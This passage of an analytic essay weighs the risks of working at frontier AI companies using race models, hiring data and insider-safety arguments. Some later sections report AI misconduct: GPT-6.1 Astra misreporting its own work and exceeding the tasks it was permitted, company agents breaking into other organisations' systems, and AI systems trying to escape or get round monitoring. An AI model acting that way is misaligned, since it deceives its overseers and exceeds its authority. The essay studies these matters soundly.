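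Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested both predictions in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. They asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were and compared the ratings with wages. After they allowed for differences in workers, jobs and industries, an industry one standard deviation higher on the immorality scale paid 7% to 15% more, depending on which industries they included and who did the rating. Weapons and tobacco may differ from hotels in unmeasured ways, so the researchers also set up labour markets in the laboratory.

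In the first experiment, 240 participants first played a game where they could lie about a die roll for money, at the expense of another player and a donation for malaria treatment. The researchers classed the 27.5% who lied for gain as having low moral concern. Participants then competed in groups of six over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client who had to choose among ten options. In the neutral version, they recommended an option that helped the client and the charity. In the immoral version, they had to recommend the only option that paid the client nothing and took away a child's malaria treatment, and say it would save the most children.

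Nearly everyone sought the neutral job. People with low moral concern offered to do the immoral one 91% of the time, and the others 62% of the time. The immoral job paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round on average, and the gap did not shrink as participants watched others profit. The neutral markets settled at about six jobs a round, while the immoral ones stayed below four. The computer-simulated employers hired fewer people as wages rose, so refusals reduced the harm.

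The second experiment removed that possibility, so it comes closest to George's case. The researchers fixed the number of jobs at four, and computer workers would fill any that the human participants refused. The immoral job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. A worker could give up 0.20 francs of pay to shrink the transfer by a third, but the computer workers never did. Anyone who cared only about results therefore had a reason to take the job and shrink the transfer.

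The 354 participants behaved differently. People with high moral concern sought the immoral job less often than the others (79% against 97%), asked for more pay, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to work in it. One person left the session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the final donations. When the same kind of job moved money towards gun safety, the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared.

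So the older chemist is probably right about the replacement. Across the harmful and beneficial versions of the job, workers with high moral concern paid for the better outcome 40% of the time, and those with low concern 16% of the time. The full transfer left the two organisations 1.20 francs further apart, and paying for the better outcome reduced that by 0.40 francs. If the same rates hold for the harmful job alone, having a high-concern worker do it instead of a low-concern one prevents about 0.10 francs of harm per job, or 8%. That is a small steering effect, in a setting where r was zero by design.

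Contrary to the researchers' prediction, workers in the immoral job paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while workers in the moral job paid to increase the benefit only 17% of the time. The immoral job's higher wages may explain part of this. The researchers also tentatively suggest that people in a bad job want to make amends, while people in a good one feel they have done enough. A replacement with few scruples may therefore behave somewhat better in the job than his reputation suggests.

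The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and nobody's career was at stake. Still, there are hints of the same sorting in AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who said Dario Amodei has worried about new recruits coming to Anthropic for the money and not the mission. The pattern probably depends on the job. The runner-up for a safety research job is likely to fear AI too, because such people apply for those jobs, while the runner-up for a job speeding up training may never have thought about the danger.

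### The market for AI researchers

Reports of very high pay are the most striking evidence that researchers are scarce, but also the least reliable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Meta was offering some researchers more than $100 million for the first year and as much as $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesman said such reports misrepresented its pay packages, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, though OpenAI raised its own pay in response. Even if the figures are right, they apply to only a handful of people, so an ordinary applicant can learn little from them.

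Pay further down the scale is more informative. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. In China, an ordinary AI researcher at a large company told 华尔街见闻, for *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, that the pay such researchers will accept has risen in a year from over one million yuan to over two million. It would be hard for pay to double if higher pay could quickly draw in enough capable people. This suggests that the supply of such people responds little to pay in the short run, which makes r high.

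AI posts are also hard to fill outside the frontier companies. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, one technology executive says that AI posts that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six or more. He lists AI safety researchers and the engineers who build the models among the people the big companies recruit most aggressively. 80,000 Hours describes safety roles at frontier companies as very hard to fill too. A high r strengthens the case for joining if you would do useful safety work, but weakens it if you would speed up training.

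Someone who declines a job at a frontier company may be hard to replace, even though these companies receive a great many applications. The applications show only that many people want the job. A headhunter quoted by 华尔街见闻 thinks only about 200 people in all of China could lead the large-scale pretraining of a model.

Companies do much of their hiring from each other. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) cites data showing that Meta brought in 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Over the same period, Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%. A company growing that fast can't have a tight cap on posts, so its r for a good candidate is probably high. But when it hires a researcher from OpenAI, the total number of researchers in frontier AI stays the same.

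Frontier companies also recruit from outside the industry. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) cites a count by The Atlantic, which found that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 professors from American universities in the past few years. These professors add to the field now, but their departure may shrink it later, because they no longer train students whom the companies would have hired.

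For a capable research engineer from outside the frontier companies, this evidence suggests that r is above a half, perhaps around 0.7 over the next year or two. That is a judgment, since nobody has published the elasticities, and 0.4 or 0.9 would not be unreasonable. r should be lower for jobs that many people could do equally well, such as communications or office management, and should fall over a longer period as high pay leads more students to train for the work. For a person who would otherwise join a rival frontier company, r measured across the whole field is about zero.

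### When an AI system can fill the post

Companies can now give some research work to AI systems instead of people. Axios reports that some researchers think they have limited time left to earn a premium for their expertise, because they expect AI to automate more of the work of building new models. If they are right, r should fall along with their bargaining power.

The second Swiss experiment already contained a crude version of this. Whenever human workers refused or asked for too much, a computer worker took the job, and the amount of work done stayed the same. An AI company with a vacant engineering post could likewise run more copies of its model. To put this into the formula, we have to count the AI systems as workers. Their labour responds strongly to what the company will spend, so the elasticity of supply rises. If it went from 3 to 18 while the elasticity of demand stayed at 2,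 r would drop from 0.4 to 0.1. (The same substitution would weaken a strike.)

The danger depends on how much more work gets done because she joined, which a count of human staff doesn't measure. The company might have one more employee but get little more done, since a machine would have done her job almost as well.

Two things keep r from falling to zero. First, AI systems need computing power, which frontier companies also need for their experiments, so using a model to replace a missing engineer takes chips away from something else. Second, somebody has to decide what the systems should work on. Epoch AI expects researchers with deep intuitions and long experience managing research to become more productive, and to earn even more, as they shift to directing large numbers of AI systems. Such a researcher would be hard to replace, so her refusal would leave a larger gap than it does today.

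Automation therefore makes "someone else will do it" truer for an engineer who writes routine code and less true for the few people who choose the experiments. Someone planning to stay five years can't assume that r will stay constant. A new engineer might add 0.7 of a worker in her first year and 0.2 in her fourth, if models can do most of her job by then and she hasn't moved on to directing them.

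## What the extra work does to speed and to a race

If a recruit adds 0.7 of a worker to a dangerous project, the danger she adds depends on h, the risk added by one extra worker's output. Much of this risk comes from speed, because a project that finishes sooner leaves everyone else less time to prepare. To estimate h, we need to know how much sooner the project finishes with one extra worker and how much the lost time would have reduced the risk.

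### From one worker to days, and from days to risk

Let N be the number of people doing the work and T the time left until they finish. Assume their speed is proportional to N to the power k. If k is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed. If k is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the staff, because people duplicate one another's work and wait for the same equipment.

The amount of work left is fixed, so a small rise in speed shortens T by the same fraction. Adding a workers raises N by the fraction a / N, which raises the speed by about k × a / N. Therefore

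time saved ≈ T × k × a / N

Suppose a company has 2,000 people working on a powerful AI system and is three years from finishing. If k is 0.5 and a newcomer adds the equivalent of one full worker, she brings the finish forward by 3 × 0.5 × 1 / 2,000 = 0.00075 years, or about six and a half hours. If a year's delay would cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is 10,000 risk units, then h is 0.00075 × 10,000 = 7.5 risk units.

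All these inputs are invented, and so are the ranges below, which change one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | h over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left (T) | 3 years | 1 to 5 years | 2.5 to 12.5 |
| Returns to staff (k) | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 3 to 12 |
| Staff (N) | 2,000 | 10,000 to 500 | 1.5 to 30 |
| Cut in risk from a year's delay | 1 percentage point | −1 to 10 points | −7.5 to 75 |

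The value of delay matters most. It has the widest range and is the only input here that can make h negative. The number of staff, N, comes next. For someone who counts the whole field as the project, N is the number of research staff in the field.

The formula assumes that only the staff changes, but AI companies also keep getting more computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies whose computing power doubles every six months, with an exponent of 0.5 on the computing power they put into research. With constant computing power, a company that halved the share it puts into research would take 25 months to finish an 18-month project. In Gan's model it takes 22, because a slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage. The same correction would lower h in the three-year example from 7.5 to about 3.2. This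 change is small compared with the uncertainty about what delay is worth, so 7.5 will do as a working figure.

Gan also calculates how delay would change the risk of catastrophe during a "takeoff period", in which AI systems go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time to make each later stage less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to any dangerous system in use, which carries some risk every month. In the main scenario, if all three companies took a month longer, the extra knowledge would cut the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points and the extra exposure would add about 0.65.

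At that rate, a gain of 0.27 days by one of the three companies would add about 60 risk units, eight times the working figure. The scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan takes that number from a forecasting group's worked example and calls it illustrative. A starting chance of 25% would give about 40 units. But if people learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure, and h would be negative.

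### Safety research that speeds the project up

A safety researcher can also make the project finish sooner. People have argued at length about whether this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings.

Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to before that work thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took no interest in the deeper problems, such as that a model may learn to give answers that look good to the raters but aren't. He wanted a working version so that people could observe these failures and try to fix them. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same components.

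Christiano doesn't think the work hastened powerful AI much. Companies could get nearly the same commercial results by training models to imitate good answers, and it was increasingly certain that someone else would have developed RLHF. He would "wildly guess" that everything he did at OpenAI up to 2020, including work on early language models, put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, and that it brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That is at least ten times the 0.27 days in the example, which seems reasonable for someone so influential. He adds that losing a week mattered less in 2018, when few people were doing anything about the risk.

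One critic, commenting on the post, credited RLHF with most of the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. The critic compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. They also denied that RLHF was about to appear anyway, since the only other capabilities-focused company that had set it up was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, but would soon have noticed anyway.

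Their positions were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. If a year's delay is worth one percentage point, that speedup is 190 to 770 risk units, shared among everyone who made the release possible. The critic thought the $10 billion would hasten dangerous AI perhaps three to five times as much as the same amount of ordinary investment.

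They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the critic considered commercially unviable. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had released it without RLHF. If that guess is correct, the chatbot would be good evidence for the critic's view.

Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is true of the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF was coming anyway, his work gave safety researchers an earlier start and gave companies a better product earlier. If he discounts the second effect because others would have produced it, he must discount the first too. Whether the work did good overall depends on what safety researchers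 learned in the time they gained, and neither side measured that.

Someone considering a safety job can estimate a separate h for it by asking how much of the work the product teams will use. If a safety researcher speeds up the project a tenth as much as an ordinary engineer does, her h is 0.75 in the example. A researcher who makes a new kind of product possible could have an h far above 7.5.

### Computing power that accumulates

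Some people think slowing AI down now could make it more dangerous later. Chip makers keep producing chips during a slowdown, so when it ends, companies can use the accumulated computing power to advance very quickly. AI researchers call this kind of unused potential an overhang.

Christiano makes a version of this argument about public awareness and spending. He thinks that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer and then reacted more abruptly. He would also prefer that the training runs for the first transformative systems cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending that starts low can rise faster later. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so an abrupt finish would shorten the period when their work is most valuable.

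If a slowdown adds 12 months now, but the chips accumulated during it shorten the final stage from nine months to six, the project finishes nine months later than it otherwise would. Safety researchers gain 12 early months and lose three late ones, so they are worse off if a late month is worth more than four times as much as an early one.

One reply to Christiano was that it would be even better if people then decided together not to rush. His argument assumes that the later rush will happen. It also assumes that the chips will pile up whether or not AI companies are buying them, but a long slowdown would presumably lead chip makers to build fewer factories.

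In Gan's model, computing power accumulates during a slowdown, but delay still lowers the risk considerably. However, Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety work early on as near the end, which Christiano disputes. Christiano says only that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down, so on his view h would be small but positive. His argument also weakens as dangerous systems get closer, because a delay then adds to the late months he considers most valuable.

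### Racing to the precipice

So far h has not accounted for competitors. If several companies are racing, a new recruit can also change how carefully they work and which of them wins.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

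A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e / μ. But it had a 1 / n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε / n. The two balance when

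s = μ / (e × n)

Teams take full precautions if this is 1 or more. The formula implies that they are less careful when there are more of them, when they dislike one another more, and when capability matters less than taking risks.

Information changes the result. With μ set at 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
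|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

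When all the capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's, and it would then succeed with probability s − Δ. If it holds back, its expected payoff from the leader's success is s × (1 − e). Holding back is at least as good as long as s is no more than Δ / e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

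In this model, the effect of joining depends on which team the recruit strengthens. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70%. A recruit who adds 0.1 to the leader's capability lowers that probability to 60%, while one who adds 0.1 to the second team's raises it to 80%. Strengthening the third team changes nothing unless it moves up to second place. But no team in the model is more careful by nature than another, and nobody loses anything if the AI arrives sooner.

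### Later models, and safer methods that invite more risk

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. In their model, giving each company more resources always makes powerful AI arrive sooner. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when there are few companies, the extra resources can also make that AI safer, because the companies spend some of them on safety. A skilled recruit is a small extra resource, so h depends partly on how many companies are competing.

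In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find, by contrast, that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress for a while, because a company that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In their model, two companies continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and both risk a disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of that knowledge. They race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing can't last, and the leader stops to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, they may settle into either pattern.

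The two models give different results because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to one another, so learning about a rival can only tempt them to cut corners. Frontier AI companies release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems better for judging whether openness helps.

Making AI safer can also lead developers to take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, which found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell notes that such behaviour can cancel some or all of a safety gain, or even leave the total danger higher than before. For example, if a new method halves the danger of each step and a company then takes two and a half times as many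 steps, the total danger rises by a quarter.

Gan estimates this effect in the three-company model. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

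In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because a company that stops has a shorter wait for safety to catch up. A commenter on Trammell's post adds that much safety research helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are. A company that underestimates the danger is then less likely to press ahead alone, which would be useful even if risk compensation cancelled the direct gain in safety.

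It is reasonable to discount the value of safety research inside a racing company, and a quarter to a third is a fair first guess. But only Gan's model supports that figure, and nobody has measured the effect at an AI company.

### Whether to help the more careful company

A recruit who helps a careful company raises its chance of winning the race, but she also makes powerful AI arrive sooner and may prompt the company's rivals to hurry.

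We can compare the first two effects using the earlier example. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, getting 0.27 days ahead of two level rivals raises a company's chance of winning by about 150 in a million. If a catastrophe is ten percentage points less likely when the careful company wins, that gain lowers the risk by 15 units. The lost time adds 7.5 units, so h becomes −7.5 and helping the careful company lowers the risk overall. If the difference is only five points, the two effects cancel.

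If the rivals respond by speeding up half as much as the careful company did, that company's head start shrinks by half, and it has to be at least ten percentage points safer to break even. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the model's companies would race at an assumed speed, so these figures are not measurements. The model does show that a careful company has to be several percentage points safer before speeding it up is worthwhile.

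*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. It found that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a careful company that pulls ahead may make the ones behind it less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader becomes safer as its lead grows, but the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster.

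### Anthropic and the pledge it dropped

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, judges in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the company is probably good for the world, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Frontier companies can do things that outsiders mostly can't, such as studying the most capable models and publishing the results, setting an example for the industry, and giving credible warnings to governments. He considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things and thinks their value outweighs what the company adds to the race. He also feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic.

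He also makes large concessions. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future above 10%, and thinks Anthropic could be the company responsible. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else will do it anyway. He is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing good things at great cost to its business. One commenter thought the post read like a full justification for not working there, and suggested that Carlsmith campaign for an international treaty instead. (Whether Carlsmith's own job does good is a separate question, as he points out.)

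The main objection is that Anthropic intensifies the race. Gan's model supports this: the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies and 75% with three. But this doesn't show what would happen without Anthropic. The companies in the model are all equally careful, whereas Carlsmith's case depends on Anthropic being more careful than the others. Carlsmith also notes that it matters what Anthropic's staff would do instead. If they all went to work for its competitors, there would be one fewer company but just as many people building AI.

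Anthropic's own policy is some evidence of how careful it is. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards it would need at each level of danger its models reached. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

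When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked. It had led the company to build stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. But Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some of the later requirements were impossible for any company to meet alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

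The company also argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). On that view, a pause could leave the world less safe. In Gan's model, however, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% if one of the three companies almost stops its capability research. The others slow down somewhat, but most of the fall comes from removing the danger that the company itself was creating. A common rule for all three would lower the probability to 6%.

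Anthropic's argument can still hold despite this result if the remaining companies are much less careful than Anthropic, because a race without it would then be worse in a way that Gan leaves out. But dropping the pledge gives outsiders reason to think this difference in care is smaller than they had believed, because a company that adjusts its precautions to its rivals' pace behaves more like the identical teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

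Anthropic's six-week delay is also evidence, because the company announced it nine months after dropping the pledge, when no promise required it to. But Anthropic has not shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its place in the race. On the figures above, someone who thinks Anthropic is ten points safer than its rivals can still justify speeding it up if the rivals don't respond. If the loss of the pledge lowers her estimate to three points, the same figures give an h of 3, and her work speeding up training adds to the risk.

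## Making the project safer from inside

An engineer whose work on training would add to the risk might lower it by taking a different job at the same company, or by using her position to change what the company does. Any risk she removes beyond what her replacement would have removed counts towards the steering effect, s.

She could try four routes, which require quite different positions.

| Route | Access and seniority it needs | Where it tends to fail |
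|---|---|---|
| Doing safety work the project would otherwise lack | Access to the models and some computing power; a junior post can be enough | The company ignores the work, or someone else would have done it |
| Shaping rules and release decisions | A vote, or the trust of someone who has one | The safer choice costs more than the company will pay |
| Producing evidence that outsiders can use | Access to test results, and permission to share them | The company blocks or censors the evidence |
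| Warning the public | Knowledge that outsiders lack, which usually takes seniority | The evidence is unclear, or she loses her access after one attempt |

### Ten people in a careless company

A small group may be able to make a careless company safer without winning over its leaders. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, argues this in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines an AI company that is in a great hurry and pays lip service to the risks. Ten of its employees take seriously the possibility that its own systems will scheme against it, but the company doesn't.

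He describes a careful developer as one that would want less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if the systems try quite hard to get round its safeguards. Ten people can't hold a careless company to that standard. They have so little political capital that all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

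Their safety measures therefore have to be cheap, and the company will drop any that get in other people's way. The ten can still build something complicated as long as nobody outside the team has to deal with it. For example, software could check the previous day's records of the company's AI agents and report anything suspicious, without holding up the engineers who use the agents. The ten could also collect evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, and try to produce a model they would be reasonably comfortable relying on.

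Shlegeris expects far more worried people outside such a company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to develop methods the ten insiders can use. If several companies are equally advanced, people at the careless one should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave general research to people elsewhere. If the careless company is ahead, the careful ones behind it should perhaps work on methods the leader can adopt, even if that makes their own systems somewhat less safe.

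### Why the first few matter most

Shlegeris thinks ten such people are much better than none, and every major AI developer should have at least a few. When safety staff at a company with very few of them ask him whether to leave, he usually advises them to stay, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic because many people there would already try to use reasonable safety methods, so one more adds much less.

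Suppose, for illustration, that n safety staff together remove 30 × √n units of risk. The first removes 30 units, the tenth adds about 5 and the 120th adds about 1.4. The formula probably overstates the first person's effect, because one person may be unable to build a monitoring system and keep it running. In that case, the second and third add more than the first.

The possibility of being replaced strengthens the pattern. If she turned down a safety post at a careless company, the company might leave it empty, so nearly everything she achieved there would count towards s. Anthropic would presumably find another good candidate, so less of what she achieved there would count.

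Nobody has a reliable count of how many safety staff each company has. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI wouldn't give their numbers to Parmy Olson for her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. She instead asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety across the four companies, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%.

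Glass.ai used a broad definition. It looked for people who keep AI systems secure or stop them from sending users into psychosis, and it included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. Anthropic still objected that its figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three companies offered a better number.

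*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses a narrower definition, including only teams that work full time on advancing technical safety research. It counts 604 full-time technical safety workers across the field, but only 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Some of these numbers are estimates based on what the companies publish.

Neither count shows what one more person would add. A company may have a small safety team because it can't find good people or because its leaders aren't interested, and a recruit is more valuable in the first case. Olson complains that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how its AI system Claude should behave. That may be a sign of neglect, but it also suggests how much a single employee can do when few others work on the problem.

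### What could stop them

Commenters on Shlegeris's essay doubted that the ten would get much done. One, drawing on experience at Google, wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone else's work harder. Production systems at large companies are complicated and often only just work, so engineers resist any change that might break them. The commenter conceded that checking the records of AI agents afterwards might be feasible, especially if the team combined it with analysis the company wanted anyway.

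They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris imagines the ten having 3% of the company's total. The ten would be 1% of the researchers at a company with 1,000, but a supporter of the 3% figure argued that they could get more than their share by making obviously reasonable requests. The objector thought 0.3% more likely, because the company would value their work less than other people's, but believed they could do useful research even with that. Everyone in the exchange seems to have agreed that the ten would need to be well chosen. Shlegeris's argument assumes they have political skill, which is unusual among AI safety researchers, and ten picked at random might achieve little.

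Another commenter gave three reasons why even cheap measures could fail:

- **Siloing.** The company may restrict what its departments tell one another. The safety team then can't check risky work itself and has to persuade someone in every other team to do it.
- **Exclusion from hiring.** Managers may decide that people worried about misaligned AI cause trouble, and stop hiring them.
- **Small inner teams.** Once AI systems can do most of the research, a handful of trusted people could run the most dangerous project in secret.

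Siloing may happen without a decision by management. One reply was that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless somebody works to improve it. Persistent staff can get round some of that. An insider who picks a fight over a small matter can cause later candidates to be excluded from hiring, and should subtract from s what they would have achieved.

The inner team is the most serious of the three, because the ten can't monitor a project they don't know exists. It also becomes more likely as AI systems improve, which is when monitoring would matter most. Someone who joins to help during that period should find out who would have access to the company's most capable unreleased models, and whether the safety team would be included.

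### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years. Within a year both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team, as Mint notes. Leike wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

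The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of a fixed amount. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is about 7% of the total in 2024, 2% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026. A candidate promised 20% for her team should ask what it is 20% of and who can take it back.

Sutskever and Leike had far more seniority than an ordinary recruit, and they had a public promise, so their experience is good evidence that neither seniority nor a public promise guarantees resources. It is weaker evidence about a recruit who needs fewer resources. Sutskever had also voted, as a board member, to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. The team may have suffered from that quarrel as well as from the company's priorities. We can't tell from the episode how much risk the team removed while it lasted, or what OpenAI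 would have done if neither man had worked there.

### Rules and release decisions

Joe Rogero, who tells software engineers never to work at a frontier AI company, names four hurdles for anyone who hopes to steer one. That person has to reach a position of influence in a company already committed to going faster, and keep their own judgment while doing so. They then have to push the whole organisation against its financial incentives, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. He thinks safety-minded people at the companies have already tried this and failed to overcome the incentives.

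If she had an even chance at each of the four hurdles, she would clear them all one time in 16. A one-in-16 chance of changing a decision worth 160 risk units would add ten units to s, before subtracting what her replacement would have achieved. Treating the hurdles as independent may overstate her chances. A company that wants to go faster will tend to promote people who agree with it, so the more easily she clears the first hurdle, the more she should worry about the second.

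Rogero's argument is strongest against a recruit who hopes to slow the whole company down. Many useful changes are much smaller, such as one more test before a release, and may require little of the company. Staff also have a source of power that he doesn't discuss. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says the companies are afraid their employees will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He calls the record of people who hold the companies to account "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort so far. If he is right, an employee's influence depends partly on how hard she is to replace, so a high r gives her more influence as well as making her work more harmful.

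OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear recent case of internal testing changing a company's plans. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first.

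Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off. The new model was less likely to give up when a task became hard, but it didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says researchers also flagged the model during testing for trying to use outside tools when doing so could be dangerous.

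People inside a frontier company can find a problem, and the company will sometimes give up a product because of it. It is harder to say how much any one of them mattered. If the tests that found the problem were routine, another employee would have run them and got the same result. The person who designed the tests, or who persuaded the company to set a standard that a finished model could fail, is more likely to have changed the outcome.

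OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, and the company was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The case doesn't show whether safety staff would have influence over a danger that customers would never notice, which would be a harder test. Cancelling the model's public release also leaves the company free to keep using it internally.

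### Hans Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

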